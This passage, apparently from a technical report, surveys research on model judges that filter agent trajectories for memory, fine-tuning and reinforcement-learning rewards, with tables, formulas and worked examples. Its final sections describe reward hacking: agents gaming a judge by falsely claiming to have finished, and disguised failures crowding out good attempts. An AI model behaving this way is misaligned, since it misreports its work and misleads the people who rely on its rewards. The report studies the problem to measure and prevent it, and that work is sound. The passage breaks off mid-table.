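Each agent worked through its tasks under four memory policies. Under the first, its memory stayed fixed at its starting examples. Under the others, it added every attempt, only the attempts that a model judge accepted, or only the correct attempts. The paper calls the last policy human evaluation, although a program, not a person, compared each output with the known answer. This policy therefore shows what a perfect judge would achieve.

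| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Model judge | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was never better than storing nothing new, and for two agents it was clearly worse. Ground-truth selection was best for all three agents. Selection by the model judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver scored 3.5 points lower with it than when storing nothing new. The CIC-IoT Agent's four results are too close together to support much of a conclusion.

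Memory size doesn't explain the difference for AgentDriver. It ended with 1,161 episodes under the model judge and 1,178 under ground-truth selection, but the success rates differed by 14 points. At least 240 of the 981 new attempts the judge accepted (24%) were failures, since the published figures show that the agent succeeded only about 741 times.

By the same reasoning, EHRAgent's memory was far worse. It gained 1,781 episodes, but the agent gave only about 750 right answers, so at least 58% of the new episodes were wrong. Even so, the agent did much better with these episodes than without them. When it stored every episode, about 87% of the new ones were wrong, and it did worse than with a fixed memory.

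The share of bad episodes at which a memory becomes harmful therefore differs between agents. EHRAgent sees four examples at a time, and a wrong program for a patient-records question may still show it which tables to use and how to combine them. AgentDriver sees only one example, and a wrong path contains little else that is useful. It also starts with 180 correct paths, and any flawed path in memory can be retrieved instead of a correct one when the agent looks for the closest match.

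### What the judges were asked

The three "model judges" differ a great deal, and none of them uses a rating scale. EHRAgent has no separate judge. The system stores an attempt if the agent ended it with the word its instructions tell it to write when everything is done, so storage depends on the agent's own claim to have finished.

AgentDriver's judge answers yes or no. Its prompt describes it as rigorous but sets a low standard, requiring only that the path generally lead towards the goal, stay in the drivable area and avoid collisions. The prompt adds that a path may count as a success if the car moves forward at every step without colliding or leaving its lane. The benchmark, however, measures how far the predicted path is from the correct one. A path can meet the judge's criteria and still be much too far from the correct one, so many of the judge's apparent errors may come from this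 difference in criteria.

The CIC-IoT Agent's judge receives the traffic data and the agent's answer, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. It receives no evidence that the agent didn't already have. This judge and AgentDriver's must both give the verdict on the first line and the reasons afterwards, so the reasoning can't inform the verdict.

These results show that adding a judge doesn't automatically improve an agent, though they don't show how well a carefully designed judge with a good rubric would do. A developer should compare the agent using a judge-filtered memory with the same agent using a fixed memory.

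### How an error spreads

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It lets an agent reuse good work, but it also makes the agent repeat mistakes.

To measure the effect of errors in the stored paths, they reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved episodes but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model judge, the gap between the ordinary and corrected runs grew as the tasks went on, as one would expect if errors cause more errors. With ground-truth selection, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own accepted paths than with the correct ones.

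### A memory that tolerates a poor judge

*REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. In its system, ReasoningBank, a model writes up to three short lessons after each task, and the agent is given these instead of whole trajectories to imitate. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. For a new task, the agent receives the lessons from the most similar past task and has to state whether it will use each one.

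The judge is the same model as the agent. It reads the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, then writes its reasoning followed by "success" or "failure". Lessons from an episode judged a success explain what worked, while those from a failure explain what went wrong and how to avoid it. Every episode enters the memory, and the verdict only determines how the model interprets the episode.

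On 187 WebArena shopping tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with ReasoningBank. The same model judged the agent's trajectories and was right about only 72.7% of them. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this judge with a simulated one that gave the wrong verdict with a chosen probability. The agent's success rate barely changed when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%, and was highest with a perfect judge.

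The system also learns from failures, so it can still use an episode that the judge mislabels. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be the main reason. When ReasoningBank learned only from episodes that the judge labeled as successes, the agent still reached 46.5%, compared with 39.0% without memory. Adding the failures raised the result by another 3.2 points, or about six tasks.

The form of the memory probably matters more. Synapse, a method that stores successful trajectories as examples, reached only 40.6% on the same tasks. A lesson from the battery purchase might be "sort by price when the user wants the cheapest product". That advice is sound even though the attempt failed, and it doesn't include the click on the alkaline pack. A lesson can still be bad, such as "after sorting by price, take the first result", but it gives the agent less to copy than a full trajectory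 or the stored paths in AgentDriver's memory.

The simulated errors are also probably milder than real ones. Suppose an agent makes the battery mistake ten times in different shops. A simulated judge with 80% accuracy would, on average, label eight of these attempts as failures, so most of the lessons would warn against the mistake. A real judge that relies on the agent's closing message could label all ten as successes and still be right about 80% of trajectories overall. Andrade and colleagues' work on agreement bias gives good reason to expect such one-sided errors.

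Still, ReasoningBank's main results come from a real judge that made errors, and the memory helped anyway. The simulation adds less evidence than it seems to. With 187 tasks, each success rate has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so the simulation could easily miss a loss of three or four points when judge accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

A larger study suggests that random errors do impair learning. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that turn an agent's experience into reusable written skills, using two models and six benchmarks. They added four kinds of noise during learning. One kind pairs the record of one attempt with the result of another, as might happen when feedback arrives late. The agent could then learn from a failure as if it were a success.

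Without noise, the learned skills raised average success rates by 2.6 to 6.5 points. With noise, only 25.5% to 42.1% of this gain remained, depending on the kind of noise. The wrongly paired results did about as much damage on average as misleading material in the tasks. In absolute terms the loss is a few points, and the ReasoningBank test could have missed an effect this small.

### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

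ReasoningBank uses the same model as agent and judge, and a model may be unable to detect its own mistakes. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions. A model answered each question, graded its own answer as right or wrong, and stored the answer with its grade. The researchers used the reference answers only afterwards, to check the grades.

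Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41% and GPT-5.4 mini passed 54%. In the report's terms, these are false-positive rates. They become very harmful when right answers are rare. In a collection of 300 answers by Haiku, the model had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of them were. (Haiku must have passed at least 45% of its wrong answers in this collection, more than the 31% given for the model overall.)

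On the 300 answers, Asadolahi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of having a stronger model check the grades. They also tried panels of models and a check that looked for evidence in retrieved documents. For each check, they examined how well its scores tracked the truth and whether it tended to make the same errors as the original grades. They then used each check to lower suspicious grades. Before any correction, the correlation between the grades and the truth was 0.22.

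| Check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original errors | Grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, sampled again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The stronger models judged somewhat better but tended to be wrong about the same answers as Haiku. Averaging three of them removed little of this shared error. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best possible weighting of the three, which requires knowing the true answers, reached a correlation of 0.42 with the truth.

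The retrieval check worked because it could look up the facts and bring in new evidence, while the other models only added another judgment on the same question. For an agent that places orders, comparable evidence might be the product's entry in the shop's database. The tool-using judges that Shi and colleagues tested gather this kind of evidence.

### From wrong grades to wrong actions

Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases, to test whether inflated grades affect an agent's later work. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their grades, wrote a plan and turned it into a database query. It then graded its own query and stored the episode. It graded leniently, passing 90% of the correct queries but also 76% of the wrong ones.

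| Memory | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded, then corrected | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory helped a little despite the grader's mistakes, and correcting the grades added a further gain nearly twice as large. The correction lowers an episode's grade if the query crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice, or if the result was empty although the question expected an answer. It also lowers the grade if the query searched for a name that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from an old episode. The flagged episodes stay in memory but are no longer presented to the agent as successes.

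These checks miss many wrong queries, but about 90% of the queries they flag are wrong. The rule from the previous section requires only 50% if a correct change helps as much as a mistaken one hurts.

The experiments differ quite a bit from the trajectory judging in the rest of this report, because they involve short answers and single database queries, graded only as right or wrong. The correction on BIRD also relied on running the queries, so nobody has yet shown that the retrieval check improves an agent's later work.

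### A simple model of the feedback

The share of wrong episodes in memory depends on the judge and on how often the agent fails. The agent's failures, in turn, depend partly on the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this loop with two formulas. Let *m* be the share of trusted episodes that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

*e* = *e*₀ + *c* × *m*

where *e*₀ is the error rate with a clean memory and *c*, the coupling, measures how strongly bad memories cause new errors. If the judge has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of wrong episodes among those it newly accepts is

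*e* × *f* / (*e* × *f* + (1 − *e*) × *r*)

This is 1 minus the judge's precision, with 1 − *e* as the base rate. Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time with a clean memory, the coupling is 0.38, and the judge accepts 40% of wrong episodes and 90% of right ones. In the first round, out of every 100 episodes, the judge accepts 12 of the 30 wrong ones and 63 of the 70 right ones, so 12 / 75, or 16%, of the accepted episodes are wrong.

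Without feedback, it would stay at 16%. With feedback, the agent now makes more errors, so the next round is worse. The table assumes for simplicity that each round's accepted episodes replace the old memory:

| Round | Wrong share of the memory in use | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of newly accepted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 36.1% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
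| 4 | 21.1% | 38.0% | 21.4% |
| Final level | 21.5% | 38.2% | 21.5% |

The feedback increases the share of wrong episodes in memory by about a third, and the agent ends up failing 38% of the time instead of 30%. A memory that keeps its old episodes approaches the same level more slowly.

In this model, a stricter threshold would lower the wrong share. The invented judge from the previous section accepts 30% of bad trajectories and 80% of good ones at a threshold of 4, but only 10% and 45% at a threshold of 5. With this agent, the wrong share would settle at 18% for a threshold of 4 and 10% for a threshold of 5. The formula depends only on the ratio of *f* to *r*, so it does not account for the smaller memory that lower recall produces. In practice, a smaller memory is less likely to contain an episode that resembles the next task.

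Asadolahi and colleagues measured the model's inputs on BIRD. The agent's error rate was 32% when no retrieved episode was wrong but trusted, and 61% when all of them were. They estimated the coupling at 0.38. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted episodes will be wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The actual share was 42%.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent got about 46% of the questions wrong, and the grader passed 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. From these figures alone, the share of passed queries that were wrong is 0.46 × 0.76 / (0.46 × 0.76 + 0.54 × 0.90) = 42%, whatever caused the agent's errors. The model has to explain why the agent failed 46% of the time rather than 32%.

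Bad memories may explain these failures, but similar questions also tend to be equally hard. An agent that retrieves failed episodes is probably facing a hard question, and it might have failed without reading them. The same pattern appeared within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but three levels are a coarse control. Checking whether the agent without memory fails on the same questions would be a better one. The correction experiment is stronger evidence that inflated grades cause errors, because its agents differed only in the grades attached to their memories.

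### Memories that correct themselves

The wrong share settles at the same level wherever it starts if coupling is weak, but strong coupling can make the final level depend on the starting share. If the coupling in the example is 0.75 instead of 0.38, a memory that starts out less than 80% wrong settles at 40% wrong, while one that starts out more than 80% wrong gets steadily worse until every trusted episode is wrong.

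*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of split in a very simple memory. The memory begins with ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure for a nonexistent company, and some of the records contain a false value. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieves eight records at random, answers a question about the fact and adds its answer to the memory. No records are removed, and no judge checks the answers.

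Five small models each ran 44 times, starting with a memory in which nine out of ten records were false. The memory ended up mostly false in 173 of the 220 runs, mostly true in 39, and in between in 8. In two of the runs with Gemma 3 27B, the agent's first retrieval returned eight records, seven of them false. The memory ended up 7% false in the run where the agent still gave the true answer, and 99% false in the run where it repeated the false value.

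Results vary so much between runs that almost none are close to the average, and a single run can make a storage policy look good or bad by chance. Developers comparing policies should therefore run each one several times.

To help the memory, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing 15 of the agent's 150 answers with verified true ones. When these came at the start, 20% of runs ended up mostly false. The figure was 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% without any verified answers. Each figure rests on only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule. If experts have time to check only a few dozen episodes, the first ones are probably the best choice.

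Another remedy was to admit a new record only if it agreed with the majority. This did no harm when most records were true, but it backfired when most were false, because it kept out the corrections and the memories ended up about 99% false. A judge that compares a new trajectory with earlier accepted ones could have the same weakness.

How the agent retrieved records also mattered. Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with similarity search, which most agents use. When 10% of the initial records were false, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53% to 3%. When 90% were false, that share rose from 93% to 100%. Similarity search kept returning the same records, so the memory tended to stay as it began.

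Records about a single fact are much simpler than trajectories, and models are harder to mislead on familiar subjects. One test used 36 real facts about capitals from Wikidata. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated a false capital 71% of the time if they could rarely name the right one, and 41% of the time if they usually could. An agent working on an unfamiliar website is probably closer to the first case.

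### Keeping what proves useful

A judge has to decide whether to store an episode before anyone knows whether it will help. An alternative is to store it provisionally and watch what happens when the agent uses it. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give each stored trajectory this score:

usefulness = Σ (*o*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ) / Σ *n*ᵢ

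The sum covers every later task *i* for which the agent retrieved the trajectory. The outcome *o* is 1 if the agent succeeded at that task and 0 if it failed, and *n* is the number of times it retrieved the trajectory during the task. Suppose an agent retrieves the trajectory of a purchase three times in a task that succeeds, once in another that succeeds and four times in one that fails. The trajectory's score is (3 + 1) / 8 = 0.5.

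Sarukkai and colleagues filled five separate memories from the same training tasks, then kept only the highest-scoring successful trajectory for each task. Comparing attempts at the same task matters because a trajectory retrieved mostly for easy tasks would otherwise look better than it is.

They tested the method with GPT-4o mini on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), InterCode-SQL (database questions) and Wordcraft (a game about combining elements):

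| Memory | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples written by people | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful attempts added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Most useful attempt per task | 90% | 81% | 72% |

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL came simply from storing successful attempts. Choosing among them by usefulness added one or two points on those two benchmarks and eight on Wordcraft. As a check, Sarukkai and colleagues also built memories from the least useful successful attempts. These memories did worse on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every memory size, but on InterCode-SQL only while the memory was small.

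All the trajectories in this comparison were real successes, because the outcomes came from the benchmarks themselves. Some of them led to failures when the agent reused them, since an agent can succeed despite a bad decision. Even a perfect judge of outcomes would accept these trajectories. The usefulness score can find them, but only after the agent has used them several times. Filling five memories also takes five times as many model calls during training.

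The method also needs reliable outcomes for the later tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested a similar rule that deletes an episode if the agent has retrieved it at least five times with poor average results. They tried it with ground truth and with the model judges:

| Who decides what to add and delete | Agent | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% |
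| Ground truth | AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Ground truth | CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| Model judge | EHRAgent | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Model judge | AgentDriver | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Model judge | CIC-IoT Agent | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deletion based on ground truth helped all three agents, but deletion based on the model judges' evaluations lowered AgentDriver's success rate by 3 points and the CIC-IoT Agent's by more than 7. If the same judge scores both the original episode and the tasks that reuse it, an episode that spreads a mistake the judge can't detect will appear useful. The judge may also wrongly reject work that followed from a good episode, causing that episode to be deleted. Outcomes from another source, such as a program's check or a customer's complaint, would avoid this problem.

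Deleting episodes that the agent rarely retrieves requires no verdict on their quality. With the model judges, this reduced EHRAgent's memory from 1,881 episodes to 379 and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 1,083 to 163, while each agent's success rate fell by only about one point. However, this rule can't remove a bad episode that the agent retrieves often.

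## Selecting trajectories for fine-tuning

A developer who finds a bad episode in a memory bank can delete it. Fine-tuning on a bad trajectory changes the model's weights, so undoing its effect usually means retraining the model without that trajectory.

### What a model learns from an accepted trajectory

The usual recipe is rejection sampling fine-tuning. An agent, often built on a stronger model, attempts many tasks. A judge or a program discards the failed attempts, and the developer trains a model to reproduce the rest. For each trajectory, training lowers this quantity:

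loss = −Σₜ *w*ₜ × log *p*(step *t* | everything before step *t*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the exact reasoning and action the agent wrote at step *t*. The weight *w* is normally 1 for every step. "Everything before" includes the pages and tool outputs, but the model doesn't learn to produce them.

This formula does not include the judge's rating, so once a trajectory is in the training set, the model learns to imitate every step, including the bad ones. If the judge accepts the battery purchase, training makes the model more likely to click on the first result after sorting by price, and to put a product in the cart although its page says "alkaline". One such example among thousands will hardly matter. But a judge that overlooks product titles will accept many purchases of this kind, and their effects will add up because they all reinforce the same mistakes.

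### Training with and without the judge

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports the effect of leaving out the judge. The task is to split a job among helper agents and decide which tools and files each helper may use. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, generated 4,413 trajectories, then judged them and accepted 2,871. An accepted trajectory had to produce a correct result, stay within its permissions, follow the written instructions for that kind of work and look like natural problem solving. The most common fault was an incorrect or incomplete result.

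The table shows how Qwen3.5-35B did after training. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the helpers needed.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Precision, tools | Precision, files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Unfiltered trajectories | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Trajectories the judge accepted | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Without the judge, the model completed more tasks than before training but granted permissions less precisely. A developer who measured only task completion would have missed the loss of precision.

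This comparison isolates the judge's contribution, but it doesn't show how accurate the verdicts were. The only check was a second model, GPT-6 Sol, which agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91 of 100 trajectories. The two models may share some errors, and GLM-5.2 was also judging its own work.

### Discarding below a cutoff or sampling by rating

A cutoff turns the rating into a yes or no. The alternative is to keep every trajectory and train more often on the better ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, did this for agents that operate phones and websites. Their system clicks through an app, has GPT-4o invent tasks that fit what it found, and has GPT-4o attempt them. A GPT-4o judge then reads the list of steps and the last three screenshots and rates the attempt from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence. With *N* trajectories and ratings *R*, the chance of drawing trajectory *i* at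 each training step is:

*P*(*i*) = *R*ᵢ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_N)

A trajectory rated 5 is five times as likely to be sampled as one rated 1, and incomplete attempts stay in the training data at a lower weight. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of 100 trajectories.

Under the rubric, the judge should also consider a higher rating for a valuable attempt at a complex task, even an unfinished one. Raising a rating from 3 to 4 makes a trajectory only a third more likely to be sampled under proportional sampling, but with a threshold of 4 it would determine whether the trajectory is accepted at all.

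Sun and colleagues compared proportional sampling with treating all trajectories equally and with keeping only the complete ones. Proportional sampling worked best, most clearly on tasks where the agent gets a goal and has to plan the steps itself. Keeping only complete trajectories helped slightly on those tasks but lowered performance on tasks where the agent is told each next step. One likely reason is that an agent can fail a task even when most of its actions are correct. The complete-only set was also smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

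Proportional sampling is a weak filter, though. In the invented example from the section on thresholds, where 30% of the 1,000 trajectories are good, sampling in proportion to the judge's ratings would draw a good trajectory 41% of the time, compared with 53% for a threshold of 4. Squaring the ratings first would raise the 41% to 48%. Proportional sampling therefore makes most sense when failed attempts contain a lot of useful work.

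Ratings can also supply pairs of attempts for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better attempt in each pair. A small model that Ding trained on pairs ranked by AdaRubric succeeded 6.8 to 8.5 percentage points more often on three benchmarks than the same model trained on pairs ranked by the best competing judge.

### Choosing among attempts that all succeeded

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, tested whether selecting trajectories for quality still helps when a program can check the outcome. They started with 258,134 attempts at software repairs by a large Qwen model, of which 155,144 had passed their tests. After they removed those too long for training, 38,382 remained. They selected 1,024 of these in several ways, fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software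 issues.

Their own method is a structural score, which a program computes from the log without using a language model. It is a weighted average of seven measures, each between 0 and 1, in four groups:

| Group | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.40 | The text the agent reads becomes less varied, and it works with fewer files towards the end |
| Intent | 0.25 | The agent takes the kind of action it has just announced, such as reading or editing |
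| Working pattern | 0.25 | It varies its tools, makes its first successful edit 20% to 50% of the way through, and tries something different after an error |
| Warning signs | 0.10 | It avoids stopping early, repeating commands, repeating errors and making no edit at all |

The measure with the largest weight, 0.30, is based on the entropy of each tool output:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) × log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the output made up of character *c*. The program averages the entropy over three steps at a time and compares the lowest average with the average of the first five outputs. If the outputs start at 4.5 bits and the lowest later average is 1.8, the measure is 1 − 1.8 / 4.5 = 0.6. Li and colleagues intend this to show that the agent is closing in on the problem. An agent stuck in a loop can produce the same pattern, so they rely on the other measures to catch that.

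The language-model baseline uses GPT-4o, which sees the issue, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, but not the reference solution or the test results. It rates four dimensions from 1 to 5:

- **Planning:** whether the agent makes a coherent plan before it acts.
- **Grounding:** whether its claims and edits rest on what it has observed.
- **Reflection:** whether it works out why an action failed before trying again.
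- **Efficiency:** whether each step brings it closer to a fix.

The 1,024 trajectories with the highest average rating form the training set, with the same limits on repeated tasks as in the structural selection. An average of four whole numbers from 1 to 5 has only 17 possible values, so many trajectories probably tied at the cutoff.

| Selection of 1,024 successful trajectories | Issues solved after training |
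|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.4% |
| Lowest structural score | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Warning signs only | 25.2% |
| Highest structural score, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest structural score | 27.6% |
| Highest GPT-4o rating | 28.4% |

The judge beat random selection by 3.6 points, or 18 issues. Random selection here is the same as selecting by outcome alone, because every candidate had already passed its tests.

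Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that two evaluations of the same model on the same benchmark can differ by up to 4.8 points. The judge's lead over the structural score is only four issues, far too few to show which is better. Li and colleagues also report that the structural score helps most on hard issues, but there are only 45 of these, and the model solved three instead of one.

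The trained models' behaviour fits the idea that they copy working habits as well as solutions. All three learned only from successful attempts, but the model trained on the attempts with the highest structural scores took 51 steps per issue on average, compared with 58 for the model trained on randomly selected attempts and 63 for the model trained on the lowest-scoring ones.

A judge can also detect differences that the structural score doesn't measure. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare successful attempts at the same task and looked at cases where it preferred the attempt with the lower structural score. In one, the preferred agent traced a crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line, while the other duplicated some code without solving the underlying problem. In another, both agents made the same correct fix, but only the preferred one tested it.

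The judge's main drawback is its cost. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would cost about $2,750 for the 38,382 eligible trajectories and $18,600 for all 258,134. Computing the structural score for the full collection would take less than an hour and cost 10 to 20 cents. The $18,600 estimate is probably too low, because it assumes about 28,000 tokens per trajectory and many of the ineligible trajectories are longer. But there is little reason to judge them all, since free test results and a length limit can remove 85% first. A developer could also use the structural score to make a shortlist for the judge, although Li and colleagues didn't test this combination.

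### A strict rubric in a current pipeline

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, use a much harsher judge. They train a module that compresses past trajectories into a short memory for a web agent, while the agent's own model stays unchanged. The module learns from successful trajectories, which go through three filters:

1. A program removes trajectories with unreadable actions, immediate repetitions or no explicit stop.
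2. A judge rates the rest from 0 to 10 for correctness, the need for each step, the coherence of the reasoning, steady progress and stopping on time. The prompt says that "Nothing obviously wrong" is worth a 6, not a 9.
3. A length filter keeps trajectories of 8 to 15 steps.

This leaves 23,438 trajectories. An earlier round of filtering had cut one source collection from 17,474 trajectories to 7,864 and another from 18,329 to 7,803.

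The rubric limits the score for each kind of defect:

| Defect | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 2 |
| Only part of the task completed | 3 |
| Backtracking, or searching again after finding the answer | 4 |
| Vague reasoning on two or more steps | 5 |
| An unnecessary step, or stopping too late | 6 |
| A full sentence where a short answer would do | 7 |
| Too few steps for what the task demanded | 8 |

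If several limits apply, the lowest one counts. The battery purchase could score at most 2, however well the agent handled the checkout. This prevents good scores from hiding a bad one without a separate minimum for each dimension. The length filter is less discriminating and would reject even a perfect six-step battery purchase as too short.

The strict rubric may also remove useful examples, because an agent that learns only from attempts without backtracking sees little of how to recover from a mistake. The ratings for reasoning are also hard to interpret. For some trajectories, a model had rewritten the reasoning at each step to justify the agent's action, so the judge was partly rating that model's work.

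Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the judge's contribution, so it is unknown whether a more lenient judge would have produced a worse module. In their main ablation, success on a shopping benchmark rises from 41% to 59% as they add parts of the memory system, but all the trained versions learn from the same trajectories.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

Rejecting a whole trajectory also discards its good steps. SWE-smith is a collection of about 25,000 attempts at software repairs, 61% of which failed. Slinko and colleagues checked 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes.

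Their method keeps the failed attempts but doesn't train the model to imitate the harmful steps:

1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, labels each step of a failed trajectory as good, unnecessary or harmful.
2. Harmful steps get a weight *w* of 0 in the loss, and all other steps get a weight of 1.
3. The harmful steps stay in the text that the model reads, so it can learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

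In the battery purchase, the search and the sorting would keep their weight, and the click on the alkaline pack would lose it. The later steps are harder to judge. Filling in the delivery address is normally fine, but here it continues the purchase of the wrong product. If the judge labels that step as good, the model learns to continue to the checkout after a mistake instead of going back.

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 successful attempts, 5,000 failed ones, or both:

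| Training data | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.0% |
| Failures only | 28.5% |
| Failures without their harmful steps | 29.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes, plus failures without their harmful steps | 32.2% |
| Both without their harmful steps | 29.4% |

Adding unedited failed trajectories to the successful ones lowered the result by 2.4 points, while adding them without their harmful steps raised it by 1.3 points.

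That 1.3-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3, but two training runs of the same recipe differ by about 1.1 points on average. The comparison on failures alone is less vulnerable to this variation because Slinko and colleagues repeated the training. Both models trained without the harmful steps did better than all three trained with them.

Most surprisingly, training on failures alone raised the model's success rate by 21.5 points, compared with 23.9 for training on successes. The model was very weak at the start, and it could still learn from failed attempts how to search through code, edit files and run tests. Li and colleagues started with a model that already solved 24.4% of the issues, and training on poorly chosen successes made it worse. A wrongly accepted trajectory may therefore do more harm to a model that has already learned the basics, although the two studies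 differ in too many ways to be sure.

The gain came despite a poor judge. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Judging 5,000 trajectories cost $660, or about 13 cents each. A better judge might increase the gain, but OSWorld-Pro showed that even newer models have difficulty labelling individual steps.

Using the same labels on the successful attempts lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%, even though the judge had marked only 4.1% of their steps as harmful. Part of the reason may be that the judge mislabeled some harmless steps, since successful attempts probably contain fewer real mistakes. The drop is large for so few steps, so chance may also have played a role.

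The method also depends on knowing which attempts failed, which Slinko and colleagues could tell from test results. If a judge labeled the attempts instead, any failed attempt it wrongly accepted would go into training with all its harmful steps.

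## Using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of trajectories, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new ones. The judge scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the scores influence which trajectories the judge rates next. A judge that was accurate on the original trajectories may be less accurate on later ones, because training favours whatever it scores highly, including failures it can't recognize.

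### How training can undermine a judge

Suppose 40% of an agent's shopping attempts are good, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Another 48% are obvious failures, and the judge accepts 10% of these. The last 12% are failures that look like successes, such as when the agent wrongly orders alkaline batteries and closes with a cheerful message, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The judge therefore accepts 26% of all failures, about the same false-positive rate as the NNetNav judge's on AgentRewardBench.

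A simple rule can stand in for training. In each round, multiply the share of each kind of attempt by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%:

| Round | Good attempts | Attempts the judge accepts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 48% | 26% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 65% |
| 2 | 72% | 82% | 86% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% | 90% |
| 20 | 24% | 88% | 90% |

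Training works well at first because it removes the obvious failures. Disguised failures then slowly replace good attempts, because the judge accepts the disguised failures slightly more often. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the agent is still improving. To notice the decline, the developer has to check new trajectories another way, such as with expert labels.

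Something similar happened in a real training run when Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a web agent with an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. The rewards rose higher than with their main judge, but the agent's success rate in tests was much lower. Confidently claiming to have finished is a likely way for an agent to exploit a judge, since the most common error of the judges in OSReward was accepting unfinished tasks.

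### Why errors on hard tasks count most

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Yang and colleagues give every step of a trajectory the same advantage. If the judge accepts the battery purchase, training therefore reinforces the click on the alkaline pack as strongly as the sensible search before it.

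Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and the judge wrongly accepts one of them. Accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

| | Hard task: the judge accepts no other attempt | Easier task: the judge also accepts five good attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.463 |
| Advantage of the wrongly accepted attempt | +2.47 | +0.54 |
| Advantage of each good attempt | none in the group | +0.54 |
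| Advantage of each rejected attempt | −0.35 | −1.62 |

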